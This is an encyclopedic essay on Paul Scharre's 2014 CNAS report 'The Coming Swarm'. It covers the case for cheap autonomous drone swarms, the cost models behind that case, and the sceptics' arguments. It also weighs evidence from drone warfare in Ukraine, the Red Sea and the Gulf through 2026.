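# Paul Scharre's "The Coming Swarm": cheap autonomous robots and the return of mass in warfare

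## The report and the problem it addressed

"The Coming Swarm" is a report on the future of warfare by Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it on 15 October 2014 as *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*. Scharre (2014) argued that swarms of cooperating, autonomous robots could bring greater mass, coordination, intelligence and speed to the battlefield. Mass is the military term for the advantage of numbers, whether of fighting units or of shots. Scharre expected much of the technology to be widely available, so the advantage would go to the militaries that worked out the doctrine, training and command arrangements for using it.

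Scharre had served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan as an infantryman in the 75th Ranger Regiment, a US Army special operations unit, before going to work at the Pentagon. In *Robotics revolutionary*, an interview with the magazine Army AL&T, he recalled trying to make a sluggish bureaucracy respond faster to troops in the field. Surveillance was one of their great needs, and uninhabited vehicles helped meet it. An uninhabited vehicle, the term Scharre prefers to "unmanned", has nobody on board, whether a person steers it remotely or it steers itself. By 2014 he was directing CNAS's 20YY Warfare Initiative, a multiyear project on how new technologies might change war.

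Part I of the study, Scharre's *Robotics on the Battlefield* (2014), had come out that May. It examined the range, persistence and "daring" of individual robots, with "daring" meaning the risks a commander can take with a machine that has no crew to lose. Part II turned to what many robots could do together. Yet the first preview that CNAS released, Scharre's *Report Preview* (2014), began with a fleet that was shrinking as its ships and aircraft became more expensive.

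### More money, fewer ships and aircraft

Scharre's central figures are for 2001 to 2008, when the US Navy's base budget, which excludes the cost of fighting wars, grew by 22% after inflation, and the Air Force's by 27%. The number of ships fell by 10% over that period, and the number of aircraft by about 20%. Scharre (2015) repeated these figures in *Unleash the Swarm*, the third of six articles in a series for the website War on the Rocks that shares the report's title.

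The figures show budgets and fleets moving in opposite directions, but not how much of the gap comes from the price of ships and aircraft, because a service's budget also pays its people. Work and Brimley (2014), in *20YY*, an earlier CNAS report, calculated that compensation per active-duty service member rose 57% in real terms between 2001 and 2012. Soon after his own report, Scharre acknowledged the squeeze from pay and health care in a National Interest article, *America's Secret Weapon for Battlefield Dominance*. He argued that even without it, the fleet would shrink because of the cost of platforms, the Pentagon's term for ships, aircraft and vehicles that carry weapons and sensors. He noted that US ship costs had risen by 7 to 10% a year from 1950 to 2000; at 7% a year, a price doubles in about a decade.

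Scharre illustrated the rising price of aircraft with an old Pentagon joke based on real data. In 1979 Norman Augustine, then a defence official, studied what each new generation of American fighter had cost. As CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* recounts, he found that the price of one aircraft had grown roughly tenfold every 20 years since 1910, or about 12% a year. The defence budget grew only by similar amounts each year, and Augustine calculated that in 2054 the whole budget would buy a single aircraft. The Air Force and Navy would each have it for three and a half days a week, and the Marines would get it on the extra day in leap years.

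Augustine's law extrapolates a trend without explaining its cause, and the trend has not held well enough for his joking prediction for 2054 to come true. According to *Digitally Transforming the Future of Defense* (2025), the world is not on course for an $800 billion aircraft. Scharre's argument doesn't depend on that prediction, though, because he thought the United States already had too small a fleet for the wars it might have to fight.

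His evidence was a 2008 simulation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much work for the US military, of an air war with China over Taiwan. The analysts assumed that every missile from an American F-22 fighter hit its target and that every Chinese missile aimed at an F-22 missed. The United States still lost. The F-22s ran out of missiles, and the remaining Chinese fighters attacked the tanker and command aircraft on which the F-22s depended. A more detailed simulation the next year gave the F-22 a 27-to-1 advantage in quality and ended the same way. Both simulations are simplified, and their results depend heavily on the assumed distances and force sizes. But they illustrate well how better aircraft cannot make up for smaller numbers once they have fired everything they carry.

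Scharre attributed the rising costs to a "death spiral". When the military has fewer aircraft, each one must do more jobs, so the requirements grow, which raises prices and slows development. Over a twenty-year development period the threat changes, so officials change the requirements again. The price rises again, and Congress and the Pentagon buy even fewer aircraft.

Scharre blamed the rising cost of weapons largely on long development times, though the usual defence is that modern weapons are complex. He pointed out that an expensive car runs on about 100 million lines of code and the F-35 fighter on 24 million, yet car prices have stayed roughly flat in real terms. Carmakers bring out a new model every few years using technology that already works, whereas the Pentagon plans decades ahead around technology that may not exist yet. The comparison is loose, because lines of code are a poor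 measure of how hard it is to build a stealthy supersonic aircraft. Scharre himself conceded that detailed studies had found complexity to be a major factor in cost growth. If he is right about time, the robots he proposed would run into the same problem if they took twenty years to develop.

### The end of a monopoly on precision

A shrinking fleet mattered less while the United States was almost alone in having precision weapons. Work and Brimley explain why those weapons changed how much numbers matter. Most unguided shells and bombs miss, and by more at longer range, so an army that relies on them has to fire a great many. A guided weapon corrects its course in flight and is as accurate at its maximum range as at its minimum. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led force with guided weapons fought an Iraqi army that mostly lacked them. Scharre (2015), in *Robots at War and the Quality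 of Quantity*, puts the casualty ratio at 30 to 1.

By 2014 other countries were catching up. Chinese ballistic missiles could reach American bases throughout East Asia, Work and Brimley wrote, and Iran was passing guided weapons to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. A small fleet of costly ships gives an opponent like that few targets to hit. The opponent can saturate a ship's defences by sending more missiles at once than they can engage. The defender also tends to lose on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the attacker's spending on an attack with the defender's spending to stop it. Work and Brimley gave the example of firing two interceptors, at $10 million to $15 million each, to be sure of stopping one ballistic missile. The attacker can keep buying missiles, and the defender would have to spend at least $20 million to stop each one.

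This half of the diagnosis has held up. In September 2025, Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell of CNAS wrote in *Countering the Swarm* that the spread of cheap drones had ended the United States' near monopoly on precision strike.

### The search for a third offset

The Pentagon had faced larger forces before. An offset strategy is a plan to counter an opponent's military strengths, historically its larger forces, with better technology. The first, early in the Cold War, relied on American nuclear weapons to counter the Soviet Union's larger armies in Europe. By the 1970s the Soviets had rough parity in strategic nuclear weapons and, by Scharre's figures, a three-to-one lead over NATO in conventional forces. The United States responded with a second offset strategy, based on stealth, better sensors, command networks and precision-guided weapons. In 2014, Scharre was worried about the spread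 of these technologies.

On 15 November 2014, a month after Scharre's report appeared, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced an initiative that soon became known as the third offset strategy. Hagel listed robotics and autonomous systems among the promising fields. Deputy Secretary Robert Work led the effort. He had previously been chief executive of CNAS, as FitzGerald and Brimley (2014) disclosed in *The New DOD Offset Strategy*. Scharre was therefore writing for a think tank whose former head now ran the programme he hoped to influence. This connection helps explain why his ideas got a hearing, and it is also a reason not to treat the Pentagon's interest as independent confirmation of them.

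Work had in fact set out much of the argument himself. In January 2014 he and Shawn Brimley, a colleague at CNAS, published *20YY*, whose title avoids a quarrel over the date by leaving the decade blank. They expected four trends to transform war:

- guided weapons would go on spreading;
- rising costs would leave the United States with a smaller force, better than its opponents' but perhaps not large enough;
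- commercial progress in computing and robotics would make uninhabited systems more capable and cheaper for what they do;
- numbers would count again, and since people and crewed vehicles cost so much, the extra numbers would be robots.

The two authors had already suggested that a swarm could survive as a whole even if it lost individual machines. They thanked Scharre, then a new arrival, for his contributions. The law professor Matthew Waxman (2014), in *CNAS Report on War in the Robotic Age*, wished they had offered more policy recommendations.

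The first two offset strategies assumed an enemy with larger forces. Scharre wrote in 2015 that if robots were cheap enough, the United States might now have the larger force as well as the better technology, and "offset" might be the wrong word.

Others in the Pentagon were asking similar questions. In November 2014 Frank Kendall, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, commissioned a study of autonomy from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers. *The Military's New Year's Resolution for Artificial Intelligence* (Tucker, 2014) quotes Kendall's memo on what limits autonomy and when a human has to intervene. Scharre picked out another request Kendall made to the board that month, which was to compare large numbers of simple, "disposable" objects with small numbers of complex ones. Scharre briefed the panel in February 2015, and its 2016 report recommended an annual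 "swarm games" contest.

### What makes a swarm

Kendall's comparison was about numbers, but Scharre defines a swarm more narrowly, as separate elements that coordinate and adapt their movements so that a coherent whole emerges. He insists that "a deluge is not a swarm." A wolf pack, he points out, is quite different from a group of wolves. Ants can build structures and wage war only as a coordinated colony.

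Ants also show how little each member of a swarm needs to understand. An ant carrying food home leaves a trail of scent. Ants on the faster route get back sooner, so scent builds up faster there. The stronger scent draws more ants, which add more scent, until the colony converges on the best route without any ant having compared the routes.

A swarm differs from a group of separately programmed drones in how it responds when something goes wrong. Suppose a force launches a hundred drones, each with its own target and a fixed flight path, and the enemy shoots down ten, leaving their targets safe. In a swarm, the other ninety would detect the loss and redistribute the targets among themselves.

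Scharre thought robot swarms differed from natural ones in a few important ways. Engineers design them, and they ultimately work on tasks set by people, whereas an ant colony is a product of evolution and has no central controller. Robots can also exchange complex signals over long distances, and a swarm can include different types of robot.

Much of what is called swarming doesn't meet this standard. As late as August 2025, Bates and Quick (2025) wrote in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* that the "swarming" then available was only "robotic maneuver en masse", in which many machines move at once without solving problems together.

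### From melee to swarm

Scharre took his historical frame from the theory of swarming that John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt developed at RAND in *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (2000). He dates the monograph to 2005, but RAND's catalogue lists it under 2000, which fits the text, whose most recent example is the protest against the World Trade Organization in Seattle in late 1999. The theory therefore predates the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan that made drones familiar, and it describes swarms of people.

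Arquilla and Ronfeldt divide the history of fighting into four forms, and each form needs more information than the one before:

- In a **melee** everyone fights alone, with shouts and gestures for communication. The dogfights of the First World War were melees in the air.
- **Mass** puts fighters into a formation that acts together, like the Greek phalanx. It takes drill, and signals that carry further than a voice.
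- **Maneuver** splits the force into several formations that move separately and support one another, so that one can hold the enemy while another attacks. Written orders made this practical, and later the telegraph and radio extended it.
- In a **swarm**, many small, dispersed units strike from all directions at once, and can come together to strike again. That works only if they are in constant touch.

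Scharre presents the four forms as a series in which each is superior to the last. Arquilla and Ronfeldt also predict that swarming will become prominent, but in their account each form absorbs the earlier ones, and mass and maneuver may well persist. Some of the swarms they describe were also defeated. The British Army beat the Zulus in 1879 after an early defeat, and the Allies eventually beat the German submarine "wolfpacks" in the Atlantic. This record supports the claim that swarming is a strong tactic under the right conditions better than it supports the claim that swarming is the next stage of war.

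The two accounts also differ in what they mean by "swarm," which is a way of attacking for Arquilla and Ronfeldt and a way of coordinating for Scharre. Under Scharre's definition, a group of drones that keeps a radio network running by filling one another's gaps would count as a swarm even if it never fires.

Scharre applied the tactic to robots. To swarm, an army must meet three difficult requirements: information has to flow quickly between all the units, commanders have to let the units nearest the enemy decide for themselves, and they have to treat each unit as expendable. His example of the first two is the London riots of 2011, when rioters used BlackBerry phones to tell one another where the police had put up barricades, then scattered and regrouped elsewhere without asking anyone's permission. The third requirement makes swarming especially difficult with soldiers. It is much easier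 to meet with robots, provided they are attritable, meaning cheap enough that a force can accept losing some.

"The Coming Swarm" connects its argument about cost to its argument about swarms. Only cheap machines are expendable, but a large number of them would need too many operators if a person had to steer each one, so they have to coordinate among themselves.

### What the report recommended

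Scharre worked through the idea in a series of vignettes set in the air, on the ground and at sea. The press release from CNAS (2014) lists four recommendations to the Department of Defense:

- field autonomous, swarming boats to protect US ships from fast attack craft;
- fund multi-year experiments in swarming and in controlling several cooperating vehicles at once;
- investigate low-cost swarming aircraft;
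- experiment with amphibious swarming robots for reconnaissance and for clearing mines from beaches.

Only the boats, which were the furthest along, were to go into service. In 2014 the Office of Naval Research had a group of small boats conduct a mock escort of a valuable ship on the James River. The other three items are requests for research, which fits Scharre's statement the following March that researchers were just beginning to understand how to fight with a swarm, how to control one, and where it would be vulnerable.

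## Scharre's case for many cheap, cooperating robots

Scharre's argument has three premises:

1. A vehicle without a crew can take more risk, so it doesn't have to survive and can be cheap.
2. Autonomy lets a few people direct many vehicles, so a fleet can grow without a matching number of operators.
3. Many cheap vehicles that cooperate can defeat a smaller number of better ones.

If all of this is true, a military could get more fighting power for its money from many simple robots than from a few excellent crewed ships and aircraft, at least for some jobs.

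### Why a vehicle without a crew can be cheap

AFCEA's *Robotic Swarms Possess Paradigm-Shifting Potential*, an article from an American association for military communications, quotes Scharre on how crews make vehicles more expensive. The military cares a great deal whether a crewed vehicle survives, and it has a limited number of service members, so it can't crew many vehicles. It therefore puts as many features as it can into each one, which worsens the death spiral. Both pressures ease when nobody is on board.

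The Army, for example, owned thousands of Humvees and M113 armoured personnel carriers that it would not use in future wars because their armour was too thin to protect the people inside. Scharre proposed converting them into robots with kits of sensors and controls that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The Army had already fitted such kits to bulldozers used against roadside bombs. The converted vehicles could drive ahead of an advance to find the enemy, make feints, or be dropped by parachute behind enemy lines with no plan for their return.

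Removing the crew makes a cheap vehicle possible but doesn't guarantee one. Global Hawks, which are large American surveillance drones, have cost more than $100 million each. The buyer saves money only if it also accepts losing some vehicles and resists adding features, and as Scharre described it, the Pentagon tends to do the opposite.

### How a few people could direct many vehicles

Cheap machines are of limited use if each one needs its own pilot. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, pointed out that a pilot flies a Predator drone with a stick and rudder, whereas an operator directs a Global Hawk with a keyboard and mouse. He thought one person could already, technically, command several aircraft, and blamed the delay in adopting this on a cultural presumption that a pilot commands only one.

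But a person who gives each vehicle its own instructions can keep track of only a few. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, an interview with Roght (2017), Scharre put the limit in single digits and compared the operator to the leader of an infantry fire team, who can manage three soldiers but not 20. He proposes mission-level control, in which a person sets the task and its limits and the machines work out the movements. The operator then directs the swarm as one unit, so it makes little difference whether it contains 50 robots or 1,000.

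This takes less machine intelligence than it might seem. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), Scharre called "full autonomy" a meaningless term, because a machine may do one task alone and need a person for another. He asked only for "operationally-relevant autonomy", meaning enough to get the job done. By his account, an aircraft without a radio link could already carry out surveillance, jam radars or strike fixed targets that people had programmed in advance. The premise was therefore better supported for aircraft than for ground vehicles, which could follow a leader in a convoy but could not yet find their own way among obstacles and people without a link to an operator.

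In *Disruptive Change in Warfare*, his November testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Scharre (2015) cited a report of one person controlling 50 drones at once. That was a demonstration, with no enemy shooting at the drones. A large fleet would still need people to maintain it. Scharre suggested building robots from replaceable modules, storing most of them in peacetime, and calling on reservists to maintain them in war.

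### What numbers are worth

Scharre's historical case for mass is the Second World War. By 1944 the Allies were building over 51,000 tanks a year to Germany's 17,800, and over 167,000 aircraft to just under 68,000 for all the Axis countries. Many German tanks and aircraft were better than their Allied counterparts, but Scharre argued that this could not make up for the difference in numbers. The figures alone don't prove this, since the Allies also had more people and more oil. The Allied tanks and aircraft also had crews, many of whom died. Scharre hoped robots could provide the advantage of numbers without those deaths.

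Scharre listed four benefits of mass. Suppose a navy moves 100 missiles from one large ship to ten robotic boats, with ten missiles on each. The enemy now has ten targets instead of one and has to spend more weapons on them. If the enemy sinks one boat, the navy loses ten missiles instead of all 100. The navy's strength therefore declines gradually, which engineers call graceful degradation. No particular boat has to survive as long as enough of them do, so the navy can focus on the resilience of the swarm instead of the survival of each boat.

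The remaining benefit, saturation, helps the attacker. If enough attacking robots arrive at once, some get through the defenses. A missile battery can run out of missiles, and a gun can fire in only one direction at a time. A laser can keep firing as long as it has power, but Scharre noted that it generally has to stay on one target for several seconds.

In an invented example, 60 drones attack a ship at once. The ship has 40 interceptors, each with a 90% chance of destroying its target. The crew fires one interceptor at each of 40 drones and destroys 36 on average. The four that survive and the 20 that weren't fired at get through, for a total of 24. At $30,000 a drone and $125,000 an interceptor, the attack costs $1.8 million and the defence $5 million.

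The ship's position gets much worse after the fortieth drone. Until then, the attacker has to add ten drones, costing $300,000, to get one more through, but after that every extra $30,000 drone gets through. In *The Coming Swarm: The Cost-Imposing Value of Mass*, a preview of his report, Scharre (2014) used a story about two rivals to argue similarly that large numbers of low-cost systems can impose costs on an opponent by overwhelming its defences.

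The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The interceptors are the ship's only defence.** If jamming stopped 20 of the drones first, the interceptors could engage all the rest, and only four would get through instead of 24.
- **The drones arrive before the ship can reload.** If they came in two groups of 30, with time to reload in between, about six would get through.
- **The crew fires one interceptor per drone.** If it fired two, to be surer of each hit, it could engage only 20 drones and about 40 would get through.
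- **A cheap drone can do serious damage.** If it can't, the ship can ignore some of the attackers.
- **The prices are right.** A cheaper interceptor could reverse the cost comparison, though 24 drones would still get through unless the ship also carried more interceptors.

### The mathematics of mass

Numerical strength also plays a large role in formal models of combat. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) uses two such models, Lanchester's laws and Hughes's salvo equations, to explain the effect of cheap drones.

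Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published his laws during the First World War. Suppose two forces of size A and B shoot at each other, and each unit destroys enemies at a steady rate, α for the first force and β for the second. Each force then loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are firing at it:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

The two sides are evenly matched when αA² = βB². Because numbers are squared and quality is not, a force with half as many units needs units four times as good to match its opponent. In the RAND simulation, about 5.2 times as many opponents would offset the F-22's 27-to-1 advantage in quality, because 5.2 is roughly the square root of 27.

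Wayne Hughes, a US Navy officer, built a model for ships that exchange missiles in salvos, which suits saturation better. If A ships attack B ships, the number they put out of action is:

(αA − yB) / w

Here α is the number of accurate missiles each attacker fires, y is the number each defender can stop, and w is the number of hits it takes to disable one defender. The defenders lose nothing until the salvo exceeds what they can stop, and every missile beyond that adds to the defenders' losses. In this model, a fleet can make up for inferior ships by having more of them. If each ship in one fleet fires twice as many missiles, stops twice as many and takes twice as many hits to disable, an opposing fleet with twice as many ships loses the same fraction of its force as the better fleet does.

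These results favour Scharre, but they rest on strong assumptions. Lanchester's square law holds only if every unit can fire at an enemy and switch to another once the first is destroyed. If the units can fight only one at a time, as in a narrow pass, numbers count no more than quality. A hundred drones that all chase the same target will gain much less from their numbers than the square law predicts, so the case for mass depends partly on coordination.

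### What cooperation adds

Even with no links between them, the 60 drones in the example could exhaust the ship's interceptors if someone had timed their arrival. They would not need to be a swarm in Scharre's sense. Scharre argued that cooperation brings advantages that numbers alone do not.

Drones that share information can coordinate an attack and strike from several directions at once, which makes them hard to stop with a gun that can point only one way at a time. Coordination also helps defenders. Small boats around a larger ship can shift towards whichever side is under threat, and defensive drones can go out to meet an incoming swarm.

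Another is a self-repairing network. Suppose drones are relaying radio messages across a wide area, each following a rule to stay neither too close to nor too far from its neighbours. If the enemy shoots one down, those around it spread out to close the gap without orders. Scharre thought the same principle could work for surveillance, minefields and supply lines.

Robots spread over a wide area can also combine their sensors into an array that gives a sharper picture than any one of them could. In principle, they can also synchronise their transmissions to concentrate jamming on one point. Coordinated signals can make a few small robots look like a large vehicle or a whole formation. The US military already had a simpler device of this kind, the miniature air-launched decoy, which is a small expendable aircraft that deceives enemy radars. A second version jams them.

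Finally, a swarm can pool its judgements by voting, which Scharre expected to improve the identification and location of targets and make the swarm harder to fool with false signals. If five drones each identify a vehicle correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. But errors in a mass-produced swarm may well not be independent. Five drones with identical cameras and software could all mistake the same decoy for a tank, and voting would then increase confidence without improving accuracy. A swarm of different types of robot, which Scharre also proposed, would be less prone to such shared errors.

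### Why local decisions are faster

Under central control, a drone that detects a threat has to report it, wait for the controller to work out a plan, and then receive orders. The reports and orders travel over a radio link that the enemy may be jamming. Scharre (2015) argued in *Commanding the Swarm* that letting a drone decide for itself allows it to respond at once to what its sensors detect and keep working if the link fails. A swarm without a central controller also has no single point whose loss would cripple it.

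Scharre compared this to the American and British paratroopers scattered across Normandy on D-Day. The scattering wrecked the Allies' detailed plans but also left small groups all around the Germans, who found them nearly impossible to counter. He imagined cheap robots having a similar effect behind enemy lines. An enemy unit that runs across a robot scout has to assume the scout has reported the unit's position, so it must destroy the robot and move.

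A decentralised swarm can react faster, but, as Scharre acknowledged, it may need several rounds of adjustment to find the best solution, and a central planner with good communications may reach a good one sooner. The swarm's individual actions are also harder to predict.

### A mix of cheap and expensive

Scharre wanted a "high-low mix", in which large numbers of cheap systems supplement a small number of costly ones. He wrote in the War on the Rocks series that neither a cheap-and-numerous nor an expensive-and-few approach would work every time. He told the Senate that the next paradigm shift would be from fighting with a few expensive platforms to fighting as a swarm of many low-cost ones, but in the same testimony he expected submarines, aircraft carriers and tanks to remain in service for decades. He recommended designing them as "trucks" whose weapons and software the military could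 replace as technology changed.

Small drones can't cross an ocean by themselves, so Scharre suggested carrying them to the fight in submarines, bombers, cargo aircraft or robotic boats. He also didn't want every robot to be cheap. In the AFCEA interview he complained that the drone the Navy was planning for its carriers was not capable enough to be useful against a strong opponent.

The high-low mix was a Cold War idea for combining better crewed platforms with cheaper ones against the Soviet Union. *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*, an article from the maritime security organisation CIMSEC, applies it to weapons in the Pacific. If an enemy uses its interceptors on many slow drones, it has fewer left for the better missiles that follow, and if it saves them, the drones get through. The cheap drones make the expensive missiles more useful, which is a stronger reason for a mix than hedging between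 the two.

### New ways of fighting, and who finds them first

Scharre did not expect robots to deliver any of this on their own. His usual comparison was the blitzkrieg, which needed new doctrine, organisation and training as well as tanks, radios and aircraft. Militaries may disagree about how to use a new weapon even after seeing it work in war. In 1943, after German armour had overrun much of Europe, Lieutenant General Lesley McNair, the commander of the US Army's ground forces, was still arguing that tanks should be subordinate to infantry. Scharre saw this as a reason to run experiments in which units could try ideas, fail and try again.

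The United States might not be the first to learn how to use swarms. In *Counter-Swarm*, Scharre (2015) warned that enemy swarms might be "the real game-changer". Others could easily copy the software, and states and armed groups with less invested in expensive platforms had less reason to resist the change. He thought an armed group could already build a crude swarm from drones that cost a few hundred dollars each and followed programmed GPS routes.

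This warning complicates his use of the Second World War as an example, because the United States had the larger industry then. A reader commenting on the Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018), a sympathetic blog post on Scharre's ideas about mass, thought that Western countries no longer had the manufacturing output to compete on quantity. If that is right, Scharre could be correct about swarms, and they could still favour America's opponents.

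## The sceptics' case and the evidence from war

In Scharre's calculations, the attacker has the advantage partly because the defender uses costly missiles against cheap drones. Critics have asked why the defender should use missiles at all. Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have since tested that objection. They have also shown how well drones launched in large numbers work together, and how long large numbers remain an advantage once the enemy also has many drones.

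### Does cheap attack beat cheap defence?

Shmuel Shmuel (2018), an analyst at Israel's Dado Center, a military research institute, made the case for cheap defence in *The Coming Swarm Might Be Dead on Arrival*. He argued that nothing can be cheap, fast, manoeuvrable and long-ranged at once, and called this an "iron law of capability". He cited Pentagon prices: an unguided bomb cost about $5,400, the simplest guidance kit added roughly $25,000, and a missile that an aircraft can launch from a safe distance cost $1.4 million. A very large swarm would therefore have to be made up of simple machines that are slow, fly low or carry little.

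Anti-aircraft guns are good at hitting such targets. Shmuel noted that the computing behind a swarm also helps the gunners, because it lets radars track more and smaller objects and can work out where to aim cheap shells.

He assumed a $3,000 shell that destroys any drone within 50 metres of its burst, and put the price of military drones at $28,000 or more. At those prices, the shells cost less than the drone they destroy as long as the gun needs nine or fewer. A swarm can force the gunners to fire more shells by spreading out, since one burst can't destroy two drones more than 100 metres apart. But the shells can still cost less than the drones even if each burst destroys no more than one.

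The result reverses against small commercial drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell price a Mavic 3 quadcopter at about $2,000, so a single shell fired at one costs more than the drone.

The 50-metre radius is the weakest number. Shmuel based it on the odds of incapacitating people on the ground, whereas the German 88 mm gun he cited as a precedent had a kill radius of about 18 metres. A burst that size covers less than a twentieth of the volume of a 50-metre one. Aim is also a problem, because a shell averaging 600 metres a second takes five seconds to reach a drone three kilometres away. In that time a Shahed-136, the Iranian-designed propeller drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies about 260 metres. A computer can allow for that if the drone flies straight, but not if it turns.

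Scharre replied on Twitter two days after the article appeared. According to The Dupuy Institute, he agreed that guns could shoot drones down but said that drones don't have to survive if they are cheap and numerous enough to overwhelm the defence. This doesn't rebut Shmuel's point about cost. If each shootdown costs less than the drone, the attacker has to rely on saturation.

Scharre had in fact put machine guns on his own list of countermeasures three years earlier. In *Counter-Swarm*, Scharre described four ways to defeat a swarm:

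- **Destroy it** with guns, lasers, another swarm, or microwaves that disable many drones at once.
- **Collapse it** by jamming the links between the drones, so that each has to fight alone.
- **Trap it** by using its coordination to draw it into a bad position, as Native American hunters drove whole herds of buffalo off cliffs.
- **Hijack it** with false signals or by breaking into its communications.

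Collapsing, trapping and hijacking all exploit coordination between drones, so they do little against drones that each fly a preset route without communicating with the others. Many of the drones that American forces have faced work this way.

At current prices, the cost comparison depends heavily on the defender's choice of weapon. The table uses figures from Pettyjohn and Campbell, except for the price of the Ukrainian interceptor drone, which comes from C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026). It compares each weapon with a Shahed at $35,000. Estimates of the Shahed's price run from $20,000 to $50,000, and Phenomenal World (2026) questioned how analysts arrive at them.

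| Weapon | Cost per shot | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm shell | $203 | under 1% |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000–5,000 | 9–14% |
| APKWS guided rocket | $24,900 | 71% |
| Coyote interceptor | $126,500 | 3.6 times |
| Stinger missile | $480,000 | 14 times |
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | $4.2 million | 120 times |
| SM-6 naval missile | $5.95 million | 170 times |

Guns look almost free here, but they use a lot of ammunition. The US Army's land-based Phalanx gun fires 50 to 75 rounds a second, so at $80 a round, each second of fire costs $4,000 to $6,000. That is still far less than the cost of a Shahed, as Shmuel would expect. But a gun protects only what is near it, so the defender needs guns at every place the attacker might choose, and the cost per shot doesn't include those extra guns.

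American forces faced this problem in the Middle East. Between October 2023 and February 2024, one Army brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones fired at the eight bases it protected. It had so few Coyote interceptors that it moved them between bases almost daily. The brigade's impressive record is weak evidence of how well it could handle saturation, because the drones usually came in ones and twos. The largest attack had five, arriving 15 minutes apart.

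The Navy faced larger attacks in the Red Sea from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls part of Yemen. US naval and air forces shot down an estimated 480 Houthi drones between November 2023 and January 2025, and the Houthis directly damaged no American warship in that period. But the Navy spent over $1 billion on interceptors, including 80 SM-6s, and the Navy secretary called the remaining stocks "dangerously low". Some of those interceptors were for use against missiles, so dividing the total by the number of drones would overstate the cost of shooting down each one. Navy leaders also argued that an interceptor's price matters less than the ship and sailors it protects. Crews still looked for cheaper options, and on the destroyer USS Mason an enlisted sailor experimented with using the ship's 5-inch gun on drones, much as Shmuel had proposed.

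Ukraine has gone further by building small drones that chase Shaheds and ram them or explode close by. C4ISRNET reported that by March 2026 these interceptors accounted for one in three of the Russian aerial targets Ukraine destroyed. In February they flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or roughly one for every four sorties. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has put their success rate at over 60%, perhaps because he didn't count sorties that never found a target. Even if every sortie used up an interceptor, each kill would cost about $13,000 to $21,000, well below the price of a typical Shahed. The cost comparison may be less favourable for foam-and-plywood decoys, which make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks.

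Interceptor drones support both men's arguments. They show that defence can be cheaper than attack, but they are also cheap, expendable robots used in large numbers. Scharre had suggested fighting swarms with swarms, provided the defending swarm was cheaper or more effective.

Russia responded by building jet-powered drones. NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) gives their speed as 650 km/h, more than three times that of a Shahed-136. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reported that faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to six seconds. That weakens the case for guns. It does less damage to the iron law, because faster drones cost more. Ведмеденко (2026), in *Шахед* for the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, argued that better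 defences were forcing Russia into upgrades that made its drones much more expensive.

The same law applies to the defender, who now needs a faster interceptor. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told NV that designing one was possible but that making it cheaply in large numbers was a major difficulty. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save $25,000*, put the cost of stopping one jet drone at $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon.

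Ukraine has nonetheless become better at stopping Russian drones. CEPA's *Ukraine’s air defenses world class and improving* reported that 8% of Russian drones reached their targets in March 2026, down from almost 19% in some months of the previous autumn. In late September, Zoria (2026) put the kill rate for jet drones at 55% in *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. A few days later, NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reported a record 84%, though a record day is a poor guide to the average. Zelenskyy said that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

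The Iran war of 2026 tested wealthier defenders. Iran fired nearly 2,000 drones and over 500 ballistic missiles in the first week, according to *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026). Zelenskyy said the defenders used more than 800 Patriot missiles in three days.

American and Gulf forces generally didn't fire Patriots at drones, as Park pointed out in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. They kept them for missiles, and the Gulf states used helicopters, aircraft and short-range weapons against the drones. Commentators often compared a $4 million Patriot with a $35,000 drone, as CFR's *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* did, but that comparison doesn't reflect how these forces usually defended against drones. A less extreme estimate, quoted in Military Times' *Iran can still fire drones and missiles* (2026), still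 heavily favours Iran, suggesting that Gulf states may have spent $20 to $28 on defence for every dollar Iran spent on drones.

Most of Iran's drones failed to get through. The United Arab Emirates claimed to have intercepted 876 of the 941 it detected, or 93%. But Iran didn't need most of them to hit. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* found that the drones served more to disrupt infrastructure and make defenders use up interceptors than to inflict direct military damage. Defenders can't replace interceptors quickly, even if they have the money. Just Security noted that Lockheed Martin built about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months.

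Bombing probably did the most to reduce the attacks. Iran's launches fell sharply after the first four days, as American and Israeli aircraft struck its launchers, stocks and factories. Expensive aircraft did part of the job of cheap defences, which fits Scharre's mix of cheap and costly weapons better than either side's simple price comparison.

### Are today's massed drones swarms?

Hardly any of the drones in Ukraine operate as swarms by Scharre's definition. Stacie Pettyjohn studied the first year and a half of Russia's full-scale invasion in *Evolution Not Revolution* (CNAS, 2024). She found that people still piloted most of the drones and that the drones were not broadly networked. Both armies used them in what she called "stacks rather than swarms". In a stack, several operators fly different drones for the same job and coordinate through software, radio or a commercial messaging service.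 One crew might find a howitzer with a surveillance drone and pass its position to another crew that attacks it.

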